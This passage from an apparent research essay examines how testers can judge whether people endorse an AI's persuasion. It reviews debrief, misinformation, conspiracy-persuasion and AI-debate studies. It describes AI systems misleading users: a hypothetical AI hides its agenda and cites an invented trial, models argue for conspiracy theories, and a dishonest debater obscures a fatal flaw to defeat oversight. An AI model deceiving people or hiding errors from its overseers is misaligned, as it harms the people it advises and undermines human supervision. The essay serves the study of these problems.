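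Separating the questions seems more promising. If the tester first asks whether the person is glad she switched, she can express any disappointment there. The tester could then ask about the method, and whether the AI's conduct would have been acceptable if the result had been the opposite. *Trust the process not the product* (2019), the Colorado Division of Probation Services' summary of Baron and Hershey's work for probation staff, similarly recommends considering what was known when a decision was made and asking people how they would decide in other scenarios. This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that the questions work.

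Collecting some answers before the outcome is known is safer. When the patient's confidence reaches 80, the tester can ask how likely she thinks the treatment is to help and what would make her regret switching. The tester can then show her these answers when she judges the change. She will still know the result, but she won't have to reconstruct what she thought. For judgments of the AI's method, the tester could describe its conduct to a separate, randomly chosen group of patients before they know their outcomes, and use their answers as a comparison.

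A tester can also measure directly how much the outcome distorts participants' approval of the AI's method. In an experiment with invented products, the tester can let chance decide whether a participant's choice turns out well, regardless of what the AI told her. Any difference in approval between lucky and unlucky participants is then an effect of the outcome. Outside the laboratory, the tester can at least report approval separately for people whose choices turned out well and those whose choices turned out badly, so that readers don't mistake satisfaction with a good outcome for approval of the method.

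### Regret in real conversations

Some users tell an AI, unprompted, how its advice turned out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They were studying disempowerment, which they say occurs when a person's beliefs about reality become inaccurate, her value judgements stop being authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

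The study mostly measures potential, meaning whether a conversation could have such an effect. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of them, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, which the researchers call actualized disempowerment.

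The model detected actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720. These users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, for example, and some had acted on their beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. The model detected actualized distortion of actions in 0.018 per cent, or roughly 270. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and then regretted it. The researchers report phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." The model detected no actualized distortion of value judgements in this sample.

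Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were positive. The positive share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. It was substantially lower for those with actualized distortion of actions or value judgements, but still above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

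Anthropic says in its summary of the research that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them. The data do not quite support this, because part of the difference in ratings comes from the classification rules. An action counted as distorted only if the user had taken it because of the AI and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that it did not reflect her own judgement or values. Users who sent an AI-drafted message and were happy with the result were therefore not counted. The rule for value judgements likewise required regret, discomfort or disavowal. The rule for false beliefs did not require regret, and a user could qualify by saying that she was now convinced. A user who has just told the AI that she regrets following its advice is more likely to give it a thumbs down than one who has thanked it for opening her eyes.

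Luck also affects the measure. The rules were meant to exclude choices that had simply turned out badly, but one of their examples of a qualifying statement came from a user who had sent a drafted message and now had a damaged relationship. If the recipient had replied warmly, the user might not have regretted sending the same message.

Most users with actualized false beliefs, however, expressed continued belief rather than regret, even though the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Those outcomes did not show them that the belief was false. A man who confronts his family because he thinks they are spying on him may take their anger as confirmation. For other beliefs in the study, such as those about aliens or a romantic interest's hidden feelings, nothing may ever happen that counts against them.

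An outcome can correct a person's belief only if the person notices it and sees that it bears on the belief. Waiting longer will not help if no such outcome is coming. A tester who treats a lack of regret as endorsement would therefore rate an AI well for false claims that nothing in the user's life is likely to expose.

The study has other limits, many of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. It is observational, so it cannot show how the same users would have rated a different reply. It covers only one company's service. It also looks at each conversation alone, so it misses users who regretted a message but never went back to that conversation to say so, which probably makes the figures for actualized harm too low. People who click a rating button are not typical users, and many of them had learned nothing further by the time they rated, so their ratings are not fully hindsight ratings.

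The automated classification also adds uncertainty. On 350 test ratings from 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same severity rating as a human 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the classifiers for actualized harm less thoroughly, with only a handful of positive examples for beliefs and actions. They found no positive examples for value judgements, so the low ratings reported for that category deserve little weight. These harms are so rare that if the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 for distorted action, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.018 per cent.

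The model also had to classify users' beliefs as true or false from the transcript alone. It could do this for a well-known conspiracy theory, but not for a belief that a particular husband was lying, which it had no way to check. The study is good evidence that some people stay pleased with conversations that misled them, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

### Claims with no usable outcome

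The patient's question suits an outcome test because her illness will either improve or not within months, and many other patients face the same choice. Other claims lack at least one of these advantages.

People learn the outcomes of long-range forecasts too late for their verdicts on the AI to be useful. If an AI persuades a 30-year-old that her pension will be worthless when she retires, she won't find out whether it was right for about four decades. A tester can score the AI's short-range forecasts in the meantime, but success at predicting next year's prices may be little evidence that it can predict prices forty years away.

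When a choice can't be repeated, there is nothing to compare its outcome with. Someone who emigrates on an AI's advice learns how emigrating went for her, but not how staying would have gone. Pooling outcomes helps if many people in similar positions make the same kind of choice, as with a common operation, but it doesn't help with a singular event. Fischhoff points out that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent; the absence of war rules out only an estimate of 100 per cent.

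Claims about what other people think or feel are often just as hard to test. In *Who's in Charge?*, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts or feelings. If an AI tells a woman that her sister secretly resents her, the sister's denial and her silence would fit the claim equally well.

No later observation can settle a value judgement. Suppose an AI persuades someone that she owes more to her ageing parents than to her career, and she gives up her job to care for them. Later events can correct factual claims, such as how hard the work would be or how much help her parents needed, but they cannot show whether she owed her parents that much. She may be content with her decision five years later, but if she had kept her job, she might have been equally content and have come to believe that she owed her parents less.

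## Expert debriefs and the choice of whom to debrief

When no useful outcome will come in time, a tester can ask someone who already knows what the AI did to debrief the patient. The debrief can take place minutes after the conversation. Unlike an outcome, it also deals directly with the AI's method.

### What a debrief asks of the person

Suppose a statistician debriefs the patient. She first discloses that the AI had instructions to promote the newer treatment. She then corrects the AI's claims, explaining that one of the trials never took place and that the adjustment for dropouts was wrong. The patient can confirm the point about the trial by searching a public register, but can no more check the point about the adjustment than the AI's original analysis. On that point, the statistician is asking the patient to trust her over the AI.

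A small calculation shows how much depends on that trust. Suppose the patient would put her confidence in the newer treatment at 90 if she knew the analysis was sound and at 30 if she knew it was worthless. Her confidence of 80 then means she thinks the analysis is five-sixths likely to be sound. Now the statistician condemns it. If the patient believes that this statistician condemns 90 per cent of unsound analyses and 10 per cent of sound ones, then

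P(sound | condemned) = (0.1 × 5/6) / (0.1 × 5/6 + 0.9 × 1/6) ≈ 0.36

and her confidence in the treatment falls to 51. If she thinks the statistician condemns 60 per cent of unsound analyses and 40 per cent of sound ones, it falls only to 76. Retention is about 0.4 in one case and 0.9 in the other, although she understands the adjustment equally little in both. Nor does the calculation depend on whether the statistician is right. A trusted but mistaken one would have lowered her confidence just as far. Hidden facts call for much less trust, because the patient can look at the missing trials for herself.

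### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can accept a debrief and still not return to their earlier beliefs. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) showed this with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and received a false score. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the score at random, but participants' views of their own ability still leaned towards it. In the second experiment, observers who had watched both the task and the debrief also kept their first impressions.

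When a belief outlasts its correction like this, it is called belief perseverance. Ross and his co-authors also tried a process debrief, which explains how the influence works on people and why its effect can persist after correction. It generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the finding to beliefs about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates two case studies of firefighters, one successful and one not. Some students read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the reverse. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern they had found. Two-thirds of them then learned that the researchers had invented the evidence, had given other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship.

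Afterwards, the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Students who received no debrief put the difference at 51.8 percentage points after the pro-risk cases and −14.2 after the anti-risk cases. Debriefed students put it at 36.0 and −1.3, respectively, and a control group that saw no cases put it at 25.5. Taking the control group's estimate as the starting belief, retention was (36.0 − 25.5) / (51.8 − 25.5) ≈ 0.40 for the pro-risk cases and 0.68 for the anti-risk cases. These fractions are rough because the experiment had only 70 participants, but a debrief that fully discredited the cases should have brought both to zero.

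Anderson and colleagues suggest that the students' own explanations sustained their belief. Someone who has worked out why bold people make good firefighters still has that reason after the case studies are discredited. The patient may have thought of a reason why her body would respond to the newer treatment, and she would still have that reason after learning that a trial was invented. Keeping some of the belief might be sensible if the reason came from something true she remembered about her illness. But if she keeps it only because the story has become familiar, she would probably not approve of doing so.

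A belief she still holds after a debrief may therefore be one she has reconsidered and kept, or one she has merely failed to drop. Asking her whether her confidence is higher than it should be helps to tell these apart. A process debrief may help too, but it also gives her a hint about the answer the tester expects. A patient who has just read that people often cling to discredited beliefs may lower her rating to avoid looking like one of them.

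### When corrections work

Later research on misinformation has found similar effects. People go on using information after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. How much influence remains seems to depend heavily on how specific the correction is.

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, studied this with false memories. In their second experiment, 439 undergraduates watched a video of a theft. Leading questions then suggested to about half of them that a woman's grey jacket had been red and that the thief had stolen a camera, when he had stolen a wallet. Some students got no debrief, and others got a typical one disclosing that the study had contained misinformation. A third group got an enhanced version that also explained how memory errors arise, reassured them that such errors are normal, and identified the camera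 detail, but not the jacket detail, as false.

About a week later, the students answered the same questions again. These are the shares who still gave the false answer among those who had accepted it the first time:

| False detail | No debrief | Typical debrief | Enhanced debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera (named in the enhanced debrief) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

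Each percentage is based on fewer than 80 people, but the contrast is large. Explaining how memory goes wrong did almost nothing to correct memories of the detail that the debrief left out. This makes it doubtful that a general lesson about influence can replace correcting each claim, at least for memories of a video.

Political beliefs seem harder to correct. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content. Among people who got a standard debrief before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, so about 59% of the effect remained. The difference between the debriefed and non-debriefed groups was not statistically significant, so the debrief may have had no effect. Standard debriefs worked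 more consistently on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debrief. Participants saw a detailed fact-check and had to click a button to affirm that they had been exposed to false information. In two experiments with a total of 4,772 people, this raised the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debrief had no detectable effect. But a sentence next to the button also stated the correct answer, and people who have just clicked "I affirm" may repeat that answer without believing it. The researchers call for work on whether the change is sincere and lasting. This is a serious problem for a test of endorsement, because a tester who makes people affirm the correction has partly determined the result.

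*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) provides the most optimistic evidence. The researchers showed readers of an Irish news site invented stories about COVID-19, such as one claiming that coffee protects against severe symptoms, and then debriefed them in detail. When they followed up 1,547 of these readers a week later, belief in the stories had fallen and the stories' small effects on health plans had disappeared. Participants were also less inclined to believe new fake stories. However, the researchers debriefed every participant because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so some of the decline might have happened without the debrief.

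A specific and detailed correction can undo much of a false belief, but a vague one often cannot. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, note that few researchers have compared remedies directly. Most of this work also concerns facts a person could look up, unlike the patient's statistical adjustment.

### A debrief that overshot

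*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to a full test of AI persuasion. In three studies, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only those who started between 25 and 75. Study 1 used a version of the model without most of its safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version.

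After the conversation and a second rating, participants whose AI had argued for the theory received a debrief. They read that the AI might have given them false or misleading information and answered questions to confirm that they understood. Then they talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to identify each false claim and correct it in detail. Finally, they rated their belief a third time.

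| | Study 1 (N = 1,092) | Study 2 (N = 814) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the debrief | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.83 | −3.20 |
| Retention | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Fall in belief when the AI argued against the theory | 12.1 | 12.9 |

The reported figures do not add up exactly, probably because they come from different statistical models. In Study 1, a rise of 13.7 points and a fall of 17.7 would leave belief 4.0 points below the start, but the reported difference is 5.83. Retention in the table is the reported final difference divided by the reported rise. Calculating the final difference as the rise minus the fall would give retention of −0.29 and −0.23, so it is negative either way.

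Costello and colleagues conclude that people can be talked back out of these beliefs, and the evidence for this is good when the beliefs are only minutes old. But belief fell below its starting point after the debrief, which suggests that the debrief did more than cancel the earlier persuasion and persuaded people in its own right. This is unsurprising, since the second AI presented detailed evidence against a theory, and the AI that did so from the outset lowered belief by about 12 points.

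Comparison with that other group is also a reason to doubt that the debrief erased everything. Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started out alike. Those who heard the case for the theory and then the debrief ended about 6 points higher in Study 1, and about 10 points higher in Study 2, than those who heard only the case against it. Right after the first conversation, the gap had been about 26 points in Study 1 and 25 in Study 2, so roughly a quarter of it remained in the first study and two-fifths in the second. Some of the first AI's influence may have persisted even though average retention was negative. Or the debrief may have been a weaker argument than the original case against the theory, perhaps because participants were tired or stopped after one message.

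Several features of the design make it hard to tell what caused the fall. Participants learned that the AI had misled them and heard its claims rebutted in the same debrief, so either part could account for most of the fall. An AI delivered the rebuttal, and in Study 1 it was the same altered model that had made the false claims. People might respond differently to a human expert. Participants may also have inferred from the comprehension questions which answer the researchers wanted.

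The experiments did not measure endorsement either. Before the debrief, participants in Study 1 rated the arguments of the AI that promoted the theory at 4.11 out of 5, and those of the AI that argued against it at 3.84. Trust in AI also rose more among participants who spoke with the promoting AI, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. The only post-debrief judgement Costello and colleagues report is belief in the theory. It would have been useful to know how many participants lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments once they learned what it had done.

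In a third study, with 818 participants, the standard model had instructions to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-checker scored its claims at 90 out of 100 when it promoted a theory and 91 when it argued against one, but promotion still raised belief by 4.8 points. A debriefer who only lists false claims will have little to report about such an AI, so she has to explain what it left out.

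### Warnings that discredit true claims

If a debrief is itself persuasive, it can also lead people to give up correct beliefs. Learning that an AI had an agenda is a reason to doubt everything it said, including the true parts.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a preregistered experiment that shows how this could happen, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Some first read that the model's training data favoured sources sympathetic to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with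 a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 per cent less (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4 per cent without a warning and 22.1 per cent with the strongest one. Participants who had seen the strongest warning also wrote more, argued back more and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

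The warning came before the conversation and changed how people conducted it, so the 28 per cent figure does not estimate what a later debrief would do. The warning was also about politics, which may provoke more resistance than a disclosure about a medical adviser. But ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists accept, and a few lines about its bias led people to keep more of their misconceptions. A tester who saw only that the warning reduced persuasion might wrongly count it as a success.

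Attacking a source and correcting a claim can have different effects. In Greenspan and Loftus's experiment, students who never accepted the false detail about the camera had more confidence in their answer after the enhanced debrief (3.81 on a five-point scale, up from 3.37). Naming the error seems to have helped people who were right as well as those who were wrong. When Greene and Murphy's participants became less willing to believe new fake stories, they may have learned to recognise such stories or just become more suspicious of everything. Measuring their belief in true stories would distinguish these explanations.

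A tester can run the same check on a debrief. If the AI made 40 claims and 8 were false, the tester can ask the person about some of the 32 true ones before and after the debrief. If the person believes those claims less afterward, the debrief did some harm, and the tester should report it next to the gain from correcting the 8 false ones.

### Selective debriefing

Selective debriefing can make an endorsement rate misleading even when the debrief itself is fair and accurate. A tester debriefs selectively by debriefing only some people, covering only some claims, or correcting persuasion in only one direction.

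Suppose an AI advises 100 people on whether to have an operation. It persuades 60 to go ahead and talks the other 40 out of it, in some cases by exaggerating the risks. A tester debriefs only the 60, and 6 of them regret their decision, a rate of 10 per cent. If the tester had debriefed the other 40 as well, 20 of them would have regretted listening to the AI, and the rate would have been 26 per cent.

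| | People | Would regret it if told | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the operation | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Talked out of it | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Everyone advised | 100 | 26 | 26% |

A tester who knows only about the first 60 people can say that between 6 and 46 per cent of the whole group would regret the advice, since anywhere from none to all of the other 40 might. That range is too wide to be much use, but the tester can narrow it without debriefing all 40. Ten of them chosen at random should include about five with regrets, enough to show that the 10 per cent rate among the first 60 was far too low an estimate for the whole group.

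Researchers may debrief only the people who acted because those people are easier to find. A hospital has a list of everyone who had the operation, but not of everyone who decided against it. Training on hindsight ratings has the same problem with customers who buy nothing. People also choose whether to take part. Of the 4,228 people who completed Greene and Murphy's original study, 1,738 took part in the follow-up. If people who feel foolish about having been misled are less likely to come back, the remaining participants will look more content than the full group.

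Selection by claim is harder to notice, because everyone receives a debrief. A debriefer might tell the patient about the invented trial but not about the faulty adjustment. If Greenspan and Loftus's results apply here, she will drop the trial and keep believing in the adjustment. When she then says that the AI's influence was acceptable apart from one mistake, she doesn't know about the other. A company that wanted a high approval rate could disclose only the most forgivable errors, and a critic could list eight errors without mentioning the 32 accurate claims. To prevent both, the tester should decide before the study to check either every claim or a random sample, and tell participants how many were accurate.

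Selection by direction means correcting only the people whom the AI moved one way. Costello and colleagues debriefed only participants whose AI had promoted a conspiracy theory. They had a good ethical reason, since leaving people with a new belief that the moon landing was faked would be worse than leaving them with a justified doubt. But the AI that argued against conspiracy theories was not entirely truthful either. In Study 1, the automated fact-checker scored 10.0 per cent of its claims below 40 out of 100, compared with 19.7 per cent for the AI that promoted the theories. Participants who gave up a conspiracy theory partly because of an invented fact were not told about it in a debrief.

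One-way debriefing also makes it impossible to compare the two groups' endorsement, because one group would be judging the AI after learning about its errors and the other before. The tester also cannot tell whether the debrief moves people towards the truth or just away from whatever the AI told them. If participants who had been talked out of a theory also moved back towards it after hearing about their AI's errors, the second explanation would look more likely.

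Choosing a direction also requires the tester to know which side is right. This is easy for the claim that the earth is flat but much harder for a question about tax policy or a disputed treatment, where debriefing only one side means taking a side. It is fairer to debrief both groups at the same length, covering each AI's accurate and inaccurate claims.

### Crossing real and sham debriefs

A tester can find out how much of a debrief's effect comes from its content by comparing it with a sham debrief, which has the same form but contains no valid correction. The comparison is most useful if some participants talked to an AI that misled them and others talked to one that did not.

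The experiment could use two invented medical treatments, so that the tester knows which is better and nobody has heard of either. Half the participants talk to an AI that presents a sound analysis favouring one treatment. The other half talk to an AI whose analysis favours the same treatment but contains serious errors. The tester adjusts the two analyses in a pilot study until they persuade people about equally. Participants who cannot follow the statistics will not be able to tell which analysis they saw.

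Two groups of participants then receive a written review from the same expert. In the real debrief, she tells participants who met the misleading AI exactly what was wrong with its analysis, and tells the others that the analysis was sound. In the sham debrief, she writes at the same length and in the same critical tone but raises only points that make no difference to the conclusion, such as how the AI rounded its percentages. She raises the same points about both analyses. A third group reads something unrelated, which shows how far beliefs drift without any debrief.

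Everyone then reports their belief again and answers the questions about the belief, the change and the method. The table uses invented numbers to show some patterns of retention that the experiment might produce.

| Misleading AI, real debrief | Misleading AI, sham debrief | Accurate AI, real debrief | Accurate AI, sham debrief | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | People respond only to valid corrections |
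| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | People follow the expert, whatever her objections are worth |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any debrief makes people doubt the AI, even one that supports it |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | People notice valid corrections, but most of the belief persists |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Valid corrections push belief past its starting point |

The second pattern seems most likely when the reasoning is too hard for participants to follow, because their later belief would mostly reflect how much they trust the expert. The first pattern becomes more plausible when facts were hidden, because participants can see that eighteen missing trials matter and that rounding does not.

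If even an expert's confirmation lowers belief, as in the third pattern, then the debrief itself makes people suspicious, and the tester could not use such debriefs to tell good influence from bad. The fourth pattern is belief perseverance. Participants' answers to the question about whether their confidence is too high would show how many of them recognise it in themselves.

The last pattern resembles the result in Costello and colleagues' experiments. It may be reasonable, because a debrief can contain new evidence against the treatment that should leave a well-informed person below her starting belief. To check, the tester can add a group that reads the expert's evidence without having talked to the AI. If that group also drops below the starting belief, the evidence explains at least part of the overshoot.

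Answers about the method matter as much as retention. Suppose 85 per cent of participants approve of the accurate AI's conduct after a real debrief and only 50 per cent after a sham one. The AI behaved the same way in both cases, so the 35-point drop comes from how the expert described it. A similar drop could occur in any study where participants hear a critical account of an AI, and a tester who has measured it can allow for it.

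The experiment needs a lot of people. If later beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, it needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing whether the gap between real and sham debriefs differs by 5 points between the misleading and the accurate AI needs about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. Further groups could separate the parts that Costello and colleagues combined. One group could learn only that the AI had an agenda, another could read only the corrections, and a third could receive the review from an AI instead of a human expert. A tester could also leave out the expert's verdict and show people only the opposing case.

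Because the sham debrief leaves people misinformed, every participant needs an honest debrief at the end. It should name each false claim and withdraw the expert's irrelevant objections, since a general notice that the study involved deception might leave most of the false beliefs in place. Some of those beliefs may survive even a careful correction, but nobody can act on them because the treatments are invented.

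## Showing the person the rebuttals

Unlike a debriefer, a rebutter gives the patient the case against the newer treatment and lets her decide. One advantage is that the tester only has to make sure people hear both sides and doesn't need to know who is right.

Showing people the rebuttals is a test because a change of mind based on reasons should respond to reasons on the other side. The patient may find the objections weak and stay at 80, or find them strong and drop to 40. But if no objection to the analysis could make any difference to her, the analysis probably didn't persuade her.

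If she could not check the AI's argument, she may not be able to check the rebuttal either. Suppose the rebutter objects that the patients who dropped out of the trials were sicker in ways nobody recorded, so no adjustment could correct for them. She can follow this objection in outline, but she can't tell whether it is true of these trials or whether the effect is large enough to matter. She now has two arguments she cannot check, and may believe whichever sounds more confident.

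A good rebuttal can sometimes get around this by moving the dispute to something she can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a method of supervising AI systems based on this hope. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a computer program. The critic challenges one function, then one step within it, until the dispute depends only on which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program. The patient could use the public register of trials in the same way.

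### A model of persuasive skill

A simple model with invented numbers shows how little a belief that survives a rebuttal may reveal. Suppose a person starts with even odds on a claim. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 0 means 50 per cent, and negative values mean she thinks the claim more likely false than true. After hearing both sides,

final log-odds = evidence + AI's skill − rebutter's skill

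Evidence is how strongly the facts support the claim, as far as she can judge them. Skill is how far each side can move her beyond what the facts justify.

| Claim | Evidence | AI's skill | Rebutter's skill | Belief after the AI alone | Belief after the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| False | −1 | 2 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| True | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95% | 73% |
| True | 1 | 2 | 4 | 95% | 27% |

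The false claim survives at 62 per cent against a weak rebutter but falls to 27 per cent against one as skilled as the persuader. A tester who used the weak rebutter would wrongly conclude that the belief had stood up to criticism. But a true claim also falls to 27 per cent if the rebutter is skilled enough, so giving up a belief may show only that the rebutter was good at arguing.

In every row, the drop in log-odds after the rebuttal equals the rebutter's skill, whether the claim is true or false. The drop is informative about the claim only if the rebuttal changes the evidence term, for example by revealing eighteen trials that the AI left out.

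If the person cannot judge the facts at all, the evidence term is zero, and two equally skilled sides leave her at 50 per cent whether the claim is true or false. Real people can come close to this. When students in a study by Jones and colleagues had little confidence in their own answers, the AI persuaded them of false answers as easily as true ones.

The model treats evidence and skill as separate, but some experiments suggest that they are not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall. If that held generally, two excellent advocates would serve the patient better than two poor ones. But when one AI advised the judge without an opponent, greater persuasiveness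 made the judge less accurate. Jones and colleagues also found that the truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, and they suggest that the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

Finding relevant evidence is also part of a persuader's skill. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. The standard conversations lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100, compared with only 3.8 when the AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning. So a skilled rebutter may be persuading people by legitimate means.

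### Experiments with judges who hear both sides

In many debate experiments, a poorly informed judge hears two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Khan and colleagues ran the best-known early study, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. People answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, and the debaters could show them quotations that software had checked against the text. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent without help. But these judges lacked only the facts, and they could rely on the quotations being accurate. People in real disputes often lack more than the facts and have no guarantee that quotations are accurate.

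Later results are more modest. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

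The main benefit of debate was that fewer people gave up correct answers. Among those who began with a correct answer but little confidence in it, 41 per cent abandoned it after a consultancy and 12 per cent after a debate. Among those who began with a wrong answer and little confidence, 54 per cent corrected it after a consultancy and 62 per cent after a debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hearing the opposing case seems to protect people from bad persuasion more than it helps them find the right answer.

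*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific subjects such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, though more than four in ten people still chose the wrong answer after hearing both sides. Consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be guessers drifting back towards chance.

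More confident people were right more often. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. A tester could so give more weight to confident answers, though about a quarter of them may still be wrong.

None of these is quite a rebuttal test, because the judges heard both sides together, whereas the patient hears the reply only after she has been persuaded and perhaps has switched treatments. People who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory did get the correction afterwards, but in a debriefing conversation that told them which claims were false.

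Testing rebuttals on AI judges is cheaper than testing them on people, but an AI judge's response to a rebuttal is a poor guide to a person's. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debate, better than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate significantly improved the accuracy of one AI model, GPT-5.2, and appeared to reduce that of another, Claude Sonnet 4.

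AI judges are still useful for studying why a rebuttal fails. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The judges could see the whole problem, so any difficulty came from the reasoning. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic, treating its objection as testimony. This explanation of when a critic helps is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. But a patient who cannot follow the statistics can do little except treat the rebuttal as testimony.

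### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a rebutter with more expertise than the AI may be unable to show the patient what is wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is sound.

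For example, a fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors, and for some numbers, no known practical method can find them. A dishonest AI can claim that such a number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and assert that none contains a factor. The AI and its opponent both know that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither knows which. If the opponent challenges one interval, the AI divides it into ten smaller ones.

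The patient could face something similar. Suppose the reanalysis has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. If the rebutter checks 20 at random, the chance of finding the error is 2 per cent. An experienced statistician may rightly distrust the result because she has seen many such analyses fail, yet be unable to say which step is wrong. The patient would then hear a detailed argument and only a vague suspicion against it, and would probably side with the argument.

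Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument deserves trust only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. For example, a 1,000-step argument might fail only if at least 100 steps were wrong. If that many were wrong, a person who checked 20 steps at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. An earlier protocol instead requires the AI to write out its whole argument in steps a human can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI reached its answer by a short route.

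Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose dividing the work differently. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. The prover earns rewards for correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

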